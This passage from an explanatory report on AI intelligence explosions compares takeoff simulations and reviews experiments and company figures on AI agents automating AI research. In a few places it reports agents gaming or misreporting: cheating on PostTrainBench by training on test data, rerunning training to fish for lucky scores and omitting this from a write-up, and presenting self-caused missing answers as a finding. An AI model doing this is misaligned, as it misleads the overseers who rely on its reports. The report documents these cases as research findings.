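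Companies could settle other points by publishing figures they already have. Yearly figures for the split between research and training compute would replace the constant ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. Companies could also publish how quickly the compute needed to run a frontier AI system at a fixed level of performance is falling. Tadepalli calculates that these measurements would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, and that all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

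The share of research that still needs people is also measurable. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. The company has published only the overall shares. With the full list, researchers could see which tasks people still do and how much of their time those tasks take, instead of inferring this from METR's time horizon.

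## Simulated takeoffs, in software alone and through the wider economy

If r is above 1, AI progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. To estimate how long the acceleration would last and how far it would go, researchers simulate a takeoff step by step. Because they are unsure of the inputs, they run the model thousands of times with values drawn at random from chosen ranges, as Tadepalli did. If the takeoff lasts less than a year in 30% of the runs, the estimated chance of a takeoff that fast is 30%, though the reliability of this estimate depends on the chosen ranges and the model's equations.

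Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds presented an early model of this kind, which the AI Futures Project describes in *AI Futures Model* (2025), an article introducing a newer model. Davidson first estimated how much training compute AGI would need by comparing AI with the human brain. His model divides software and chip research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. This automation adds to research effort, which improves the software and so raises effective compute again.

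Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of tasks to AI that could do all of them, with a central estimate of about three years. The estimate depends heavily on how much more effective compute the second AI needs. If it needs 10,000 times as much, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years without any help from AI, and less time with automation along the way.

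With Davidson's original settings, the simulation reached AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that with newer data the simulated date moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The software loop on a fixed stock of chips

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, studies the software loop in more detail by leaving out chips and the economy. The simulation begins when a company first uses AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. From then on the company's compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

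The model has four main inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labor (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

This value of r already accounts for the lack of new chips, because Forethought multiplies λ/β by labor's share of research, which it sets at one half. The last input, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labor suddenly doubles. When p is 0.3, doubling the labor makes progress about 23% faster.

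Each step of the simulation does three things:

1. It doubles the quality of the software and moves the clock forward by the current doubling time.
2. It multiplies the doubling time by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)), which is less than 1 if r is above 1.
3. It lowers r by a fixed amount, so that r reaches zero when the software reaches its limits.

In one run, every input is set at its median. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and supplied half of all AI progress, so a year of AI progress is worth eight doublings of software, and the limits are 88 doublings away. The initial speed-up cuts the doubling time from three months to about 11 days.

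| Doublings completed | Months since the start | r | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 15 | 4.7 | 1.00 | 9 days |
| 30 | 9.4 | 0.79 | 12 days |
| 45 | 20.7 | 0.59 | 50 days |

After a year the software has doubled about 35 times, equal to a little over four years of AI progress at the recent rate. Almost all of this comes from the initial speed-up. If r had stayed at exactly 1, progress would not have accelerated after the first day, but the software would still have doubled 32 times. So in a typical run of this model, the feedback loop matters mainly because it keeps progress from slowing down too soon.

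The runs vary widely. The table shows how often they compressed a given amount of AI progress into a short period:

| AI progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and about three more to get from there to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The simulated company would make at least that much progress again in a year, starting from AI that already matched top human experts at AI research. To get ten years of progress in one, the limits usually have to be far away and r has to stay high until the software gets close to them. Thirty years in one would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, or a completely new kind of AI. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

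Forethought also tried two variations. In the first, the company has to keep shortening its training runs as progress speeds up, which hardly changes the results. In the second, which is meant to be more realistic, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking over the research completely. This raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to 32%. Forethought thinks the chance rises because it gave this version a higher r and more distant limits, since the version starts from less advanced software.

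### How much of the simulation is judgment

The estimates of the initial speed-up come largely from opinion. Five AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be with this much extra labor, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If only software progress speeds up, it has to become about ten times faster to have that effect. When the researchers considered each source of improvement separately, their answers implied 28 times. A simple economic model gives about 15:

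30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

The first factor comes from having 30 times as many researchers, and the second from each of them thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought settled on 8, partly because weaker AI may already have made the easiest improvements.

Forethought starts with an empirical estimate of r for computer vision, 1.4. It raises this to 4 and then lowers it to 1.7, for much the same reasons as in its earlier estimate of r. Finally, it subtracts 0.5 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. Any of these adjustments could be badly wrong, and subtracting 0.8 instead of 0.5 would put r below 1.

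To allow for this, the simulation draws r from between a third of the final figure and three times that figure. The draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 0.4 and 1.2 is as likely as one between 1.2 and 3.6. About 58% of the draws are above 1, regardless of the rest of the model. The finding that progress would probably accelerate at first is therefore a judgment about r.

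Forethought is least sure about how far software can improve. By one estimate, a person's brain performs about 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning. If the first AI able to automate AI research needs 10^28 calculations for training, its software could improve by four orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a person. Forethought widens this range to between two and six orders of magnitude.

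Human learning also leaves room for improvement. The brain may receive far too little data for its size, and correcting this might make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Better teaching material might multiply efficiency by another 3 to 300, and removing the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals between distant regions, by another 3 to 100. With four smaller factors, these gains total 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gains already described brings the overall range to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

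These gains would be far larger than any researchers have observed. The training efficiency of models as good as GPT-2 improved about a hundredfold in three years, and Forethought doesn't know of any much larger gain. But a small part of this range is enough for a rapid takeoff, because three years of progress uses only about three orders of magnitude.

The simulation also makes a strong assumption about compute. It sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, to exactly 1, so extra labor always helps. With a σ well below 1, even the initial speed-up might be smaller than 8. The parameter p makes each additional researcher less useful, but unlike Trammell's model, the simulation doesn't limit how many can usefully work at once.

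### A simulation based on research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds its model around research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It argues that this is a more natural measure than Forethought's, which converts every improvement into an equivalent number of extra workers. Even if chips limit the number of experiments, a researcher with better taste can get more out of each one.

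The model has three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. AI develops research taste. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher and which makes human researchers unnecessary.
3. AI improves itself without human help until it reaches superintelligence. The group defines this as a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional, at virtually all intellectual tasks.

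The automated coder writes experiments much faster but soon lacks the compute to run them, so coding contributes less and less. From then on, two opposing trends matter most. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, while each further improvement in software takes more research. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. The group calls this a taste-only singularity.

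The article reports results for settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, which give a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because AI might also speed up chip production and the rest of the economy, which the model leaves out. Some runs reach superintelligence within months of the superhuman AI researcher. In others, the acceleration fades and superintelligence arrives only once more chips are available.

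### Why the forecast moved from AI 2027

The group was already known for a faster forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed story of how AI might develop. In the story, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later.

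For the takeoff model behind the story, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. For example, a step that would take people four years takes about five months if research goes ten times faster on average. The model assumed no growth in compute, and each doubling of research speed took roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before. In Forethought's simulation, there is about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the AI 2027 median.

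In the newer model's median case, better taste alone does not cause an acceleration, because each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling took six months, four doublings would take about 15 months at the old ratio and 32 months at the new one. The models differ mainly in how quickly AI's taste improves, which the AI Futures Project now estimates from how fast AI has passed through the human range on other skills. The uncertainty is large, though. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the runs, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old model.

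The simulated takeoff times changed less than these ratios suggest. The newer model also includes growing compute and better coding. It gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median.

The expected date of full coding automation moved more, by about five years. Two of those years came from lowering the estimated effect of AI on research before full automation. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and an error in its code had exaggerated how much AI would help. Including compute for experiments, assuming slower growth in compute and staff, and revising the time horizon estimates each added about a year. Most of the shift therefore came from fixing the model rather than from new evidence about AI.

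### Criticism, replies and an early test

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects to the complexity of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's alternative. A detailed model can be more accurate, but it is harder to understand and can depend too much on individual assumptions. In the AI Futures Model, changing the one parameter that controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

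In August 2026, the forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added AI companies' revenue and uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers) as other ways to set that milestone. Kokotajlo, for example, estimated uplift at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19 to reach his threshold of 20, which takes a little over four doublings, or until about May 2028.

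In the full model, all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project admits its forecasters may have unconsciously favored values that fit their existing views. The same update made the takeoff somewhat slower, because the model now includes the training run a company needs before it can benefit from better software. One forecaster, Brendan Halstead, also gave a 25% chance that some unknown delay would make the takeoff last at least six months.

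*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 65% of the pace in AI 2027. At that rate, the story's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that much of the 65% came from benchmark scores and data center construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The objection is serious because a takeoff depends far more on uplift than on benchmark scores. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the prediction, which suggests that the models were doing useful work, though customers can pay for help with many things besides AI research.

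In November 2026 new evidence pointed the other way. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, an acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive settings had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

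Lifland and colleagues then kept only the runs of the old model that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the median moved later, because growth between May and November was slower than in most of the runs they had kept. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

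This method makes good use of new evidence if the model is right and only its inputs were wrong. But the surviving runs are the extreme ones, and they may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain why the model failed but reached no firm conclusion. The filtered forecast also depends on METR's estimate, which METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move closer, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

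### Loops that are too weak alone

The software simulations leave out the chip technology and chip production loops. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain an acceleration on its own: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, the slowest of the three. One reason to expect a higher chance for chip production than for software is that a company can build a second chip factory without a new discovery, whereas each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find.

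The loops also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's growth equation to a network of sectors, in which research in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Growth can then accelerate even if no single sector could sustain the acceleration alone.

A made-up example with two sectors shows how this works. Suppose that doubling the quality of software adds enough research labor to produce another 0.7 of a doubling in software. In the same way, doubling the quality of hardware leads to another 0.5 of a doubling in hardware. Both loops would fade on their own, because each round of improvement is smaller than the last. But better hardware also runs more AI researchers, and better AI also designs better chips:

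| | From one doubling of software | From one doubling of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Further doublings of software | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Further doublings of hardware | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If we start with three doublings of software and two of hardware, the next round brings:

software: 0.7 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.3 doublings

hardware: 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2 doublings

Both figures are 1.1 times as large as before and will grow by the same factor in every later round. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the table, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. If the links between the sectors were half as strong, at 0.3 and 0.2, the eigenvalue would be about 0.86 and the improvements would fade.

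Two sectors that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it together if the product of the two links between them is greater than the product of the amounts by which their separate loops fall short of 1. In the first case, the links give 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is more than 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. In the second, they give only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. An estimate of r slightly below 1 for software therefore doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, provided that AI also does useful research on chips.

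The eigenvalue doesn't determine how long each round takes, though. The hardware loops take much longer than the software loop, so an acceleration that depends on the hardware loops could be self-sustaining but too slow to count as a rapid takeoff.

### Growth that pays for more research

Davidson and colleagues include a second kind of feedback, in which AI raises economic output, some of the extra output is spent on research and chips, and the resulting technology raises output again. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, note that the extra money could also relieve bottlenecks by paying for more compute and data.

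In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a finite-time singularity within six years. No real economy would reach a singularity, but growth would have to become extremely fast well before the six years were up. This could happen while most of the economy still depends on human work. They find that bottlenecks don't change the conclusion if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough, so much depends, as in Tadepalli's model, on how soon AI can do those tasks.

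Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger model of the same process. It combines models of how compute drives AI development, which work AI can automate, and how the economy grows. Its simulated investors decide how much to spend based on expected returns, whereas many simpler models assume that spending grows at a fixed rate. *GATE* also includes adjustment costs, so a sudden surge of investment buys less than the same amount spread over several years. These costs are realistic for chips and data centers, and they slow the economic loop.

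With its median settings, *GATE* predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. Users can change the settings online, so the model is more useful for comparing scenarios than for making a single forecast. The AI Futures Project adds that neither *GATE* nor Davidson's 2023 model was meant to reliably describe what happens after AI has taken over all AI research.

More chips would also raise the limit on a takeoff. With a thousand times as many chips, AI could gain three more orders of magnitude of effective compute after its software could no longer improve. The physical loops might therefore have their greatest effect late in a takeoff, once the software loop had slowed.

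The table compares the models. Their takeoff lengths start from different points, and some are amounts of progress rather than time, so a smaller figure doesn't always mean a faster takeoff.

| Model | What stays fixed | What AI automates | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | The compute that AGI needs | Tasks in software and chip research, and in the economy | About 3 years from 20% of tasks to all of them |
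| Forethought, software loop | Compute | All AI research from the start | About a 60% chance of 3 years' progress within 1 year |
| AI 2027 takeoff model | Compute | Coding, then the rest of AI research | About 1 year from full coding automation to superintelligence |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's 2025 settings | No AI speed-up of chip production, though compute grows | Coding, then research taste | From automated coder to superintelligence: 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years |
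| Davidson and colleagues | Automation outside software research, at 5% | All software research | Singularity within 6 years |
| *GATE* | Little, since investment responds to returns | Work across the economy | Depends on the user's settings |

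## Experiments on AI agents doing AI research

Simulations of a takeoff usually start from an AI that can replace human researchers, or estimate when one will exist. Controlled tests can show how close today's systems are to that point. Researchers give an agent a research task and a budget, let it work alone, and compare the result with what people achieved. So far, agents do well when a computer can score each attempt, but much worse when they have to invent a new method or decide which questions are worth studying.

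### Tasks with a score

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can do post-training. Each agent gets a small pretrained model, a benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the finished versions of the same models released by their developers averaged 51.1%.

By November agents had come closer, at least on one small Chinese model, Qwen3-4B. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives these scores, in percent:

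| Benchmark | Before post-training | After GPT-5.6 Sol's post-training | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 0.0 | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 21.1 | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Open-ended requests | 0.4 | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average of seven benchmarks | 4.5 | 36.5 | 44.8 |

On average, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, achieved about four fifths of the developer's improvement. It did better than the developer at teaching the model to use tools, which is easy to check, and far worse at teaching it to handle open-ended requests. The agent had the advantage of training for one benchmark at a time, while an official model has to be good at everything, but the developer could use far more computing power than the agent's limit of ten hours on one chip. Some agents in the original study cheated, for example by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone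 else had already finished.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses a language model to improve programs. The model proposes changes, a computer scores each new version, and the best versions go into the next round. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster. This cut total training time by about 1%, because the calculation was only a small part of the process.

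Wen and colleagues (2026) had a team of agents research how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. This is a problem in AI safety because people may have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, although the human effort was limited and a computer scored the results.

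### What an improvement costs

An agent that beats a person on a scored task may have used far more computing power. In July, METR (2026) therefore proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which counts all costs in dollars. It is the budget at which an agent and human experts would make the same amount of progress. The agent would make more progress than the experts on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

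METR ran one such experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half. Further gains are therefore hard to find, as they would be at an AI company. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each further 1% cut in training time takes about 16 hours of skilled work, which costs very roughly $2,500.

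METR then had agents try to improve on a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random variation. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR put the agents' expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. It estimated that $10,000 of human work would have improved the record by about 4%.

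The cost estimate for humans could be far off because it relies on a few people's recollections. METR's setup was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A better setup would probably achieve the same gains for much less money, but METR doubts that it would achieve larger ones.

The kind of improvement matters as well as its size. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the four speedrun records that credit an AI agent alongside a person, and judged all four real but fairly shallow. One of them replaced slow program loops with faster library calls, which cut the time by about 1.2%. By contrast, the training method Muon, which a person invented while working on the speedrun in 2024, cut the time by 21%. Developers have since used Muon to train models with a trillion parameters.

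The AI company Prime Intellect let agents work on the speedrun for about 10,000 training runs, and they beat the human baseline. The agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with original ideas and needed new human records to build on in order to keep improving.

### Inventing a new method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can make the kind of discovery that researchers publish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results, from October. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to invent a better post-training method. Their methods were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

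On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method. But it slowed training, and after adjusting for this, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention the repeated runs in its write-up. Anyone using these agents for research would have to check all their results, which would take up much of the time the agents saved.

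Two newer models, which had probably seen SDPO in their training data, did better but still didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of SDPO without mentioning it, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the agents also had trouble making a known idea work.

However, InnovationEval has so far used only one human method, SDPO, which is a high bar because researchers mostly publish the ideas that worked. A typical researcher with the same chip time might not have matched it either, so the 15% doesn't show that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher.

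### Choosing what to study

Much of the work in research comes before there are any results to score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, somebody had already picked the problem, defined success and found an easy way to check it, so an agent working on it doesn't have to judge whether the question is a good one or work out what evidence would settle it.

A score can also leave out part of what makes the work useful. When METR asked software maintainers about AI agents' code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, the maintainers said they would have rejected about half. The same caution applies to METR's time horizons, because the tasks used to measure them are also scored automatically.

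Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as if reviewing for a top AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and extra computing power for experiments.

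The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the papers were poor, and reviewers gave them scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

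The agents' opening ideas were reasonable and resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours based on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

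More feedback or money would probably not have helped much. AI reviewers found many of the faults the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

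Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The researchers disclose that some of them were publicly skeptical of imminent runaway self-improvement. They also concede that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most of that progress comes from improving well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a great deal even if they never write a good paper.

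AI-written papers have sometimes done better with reviewers who didn't know an AI had written them. The AI Scientist, a system that Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading AI conference in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

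Acceptance is weak evidence of quality, though. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees at a major conference reviewed the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Workshops also usually have lower standards than the main conference. The AI Scientist shows that a system can take a small project from idea to finished paper without help, but not that it can choose important projects.

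Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and analyzing data. Staff grade the output by the standards they apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

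In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, though the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

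Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1 had three weeks earlier. The last 18 points may be harder to gain, because models probably meet the easiest requirements first. But Epoch AI drops tasks that models have mastered, such as making a basic chart, so the average can understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

### Picking the low apples first

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), quoted at length in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, proposed a model that could explain why the same agents look impressive in some tests and weak in others. In the model, possible improvements to a program are like apples on a tree. Agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while people are slower but can reach them all.

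For example, suppose an agent can find ten improvements of 1% each, at $100 apiece, and people can find any improvement for $2,500. The first $1,000 spent on the agent buys a 10% improvement that would have cost $25,000 in human work. Spending more on the agent, or running a hundred copies of it, would add nothing. A company should use the agent first and then go back to paying people until a better model can find more improvements.

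Cunningham and Shetty guessed, from a loose reading of the evidence, that in March 2026 agents could advance a well-studied optimization problem by about a month of professional effort before stalling. In one of their examples, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on a small training program he had already tuned by hand. The agent tried about 700 changes, kept about 20, and made training about 11% faster.

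METR's agents gained much less on NanoGPT, and the apple-picking model may explain why. They started from a record that earlier agents had already contributed to, so some of the easy improvements were gone. InnovationEval requires a hard improvement from the start. An agent that can't find one gains little from more chip time, and Fable 5 spent some of its chip time waiting for lucky results.

The model also predicts that a new generation of AI will find improvements that the previous one missed. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about a competition to train an image-recognition program quickly, describes something like this. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule, whereas the post credits Fable 5 with adding new ideas to a stronger starting program. But it still found no real improvement on InnovationEval,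 so innovating on a tiny program doesn't guarantee innovating on a larger one.

The model fits Kirgis and colleagues' results less well. Their agents started with ideas that experts found promising and abandoned them too early, which looks like poor judgment about ideas they might have been able to carry out. Better judgment could therefore make agents much more productive even if their ideas were no more original. AI reviewers that reliably recognized bad research might help train that judgment. The AI reviewers in the experiment rejected the papers, but they never saw a good one, so we don't know whether they could tell good research from bad.

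If the apple-picking model is right, millions of copies of today's agents would contribute far less to a takeoff than millions of human researchers would. Each new AI model would bring a burst of progress that then ran out. Overall progress could still look smooth, because companies release models often and human discoveries put new improvements within the agents' reach. It could also accelerate if each burst helped produce the next model sooner.

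Agents would no longer stall once they could reach every branch. Their progress would then never fall behind that of people with the same budget, so the expenditure horizon would no longer have a value. METR notes that many definitions would count this as automated AI research if it held across all of a leading company's work. Current diminishing returns are therefore a poor guide to what would happen after full automation.

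### People working with AI

Most of these experiments test agents without people, but a researcher with an agent might do better than either alone. In the best-known test of such teamwork, in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

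The slowdown no longer applies, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. METR began a larger trial later that year. In February 2026 it estimated that programmers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought this probably understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it.

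The popularity of the tools makes their effect harder to measure. METR still thinks an experiment comparing researchers with and without AI would be very informative, but difficult to organize. The experiment would also have to measure research progress, since AI can greatly increase how much code people write without increasing their discoveries by as much.

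## What AI companies report about their own research

If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build the leading models. Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on their own work that no outside experiment could provide. Most of them show how much of the work AI does, which is easier to measure than how fast the research is advancing.

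### How much of the work AI does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved for its main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure includes only production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

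Companies count AI-written code differently, so comparisons between them are unreliable. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI wrote all of Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny's code, while a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70–90%. Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30% in April 2025.

Code is only part of the work, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, also tracks how much of the company's AI research as a whole is done by AI. On the Epoch AI scale it uses, "AI leads" means that AI does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a Chinese news article on the figures, reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February to about 26% in August. More than 90% of the work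 had reached at least the "AI collaborates" level, and none was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working at the company at the same time.

The rise to 26% may look more sudden than the change behind it. A task counts as led by AI only once Claude does most of the work, so the share would jump if Claude went from doing slightly under half the work to slightly over half on many tasks at once. The measure is better for seeing what people still do than for judging how fast AI is improving.

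OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Until June, AI agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. This fits the 100-fold rise in coding agents' share of research compute that OpenAI had reported in July.

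These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours making no progress counts as much as one that finds a serious fault. OpenAI's agents succeeded more often in July than in January. But over those six months, more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

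OpenAI considers this enough to meet its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI reports that its researchers now post fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical help, and that one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. This is some of the company's more convincing evidence, and it suggests that agents have removed a real source of delay. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from agents.

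### Research decisions

Anthropic's tests show the same gap between carrying out research and directing it. The company asks each new Claude model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so real training runs would speed up much less.

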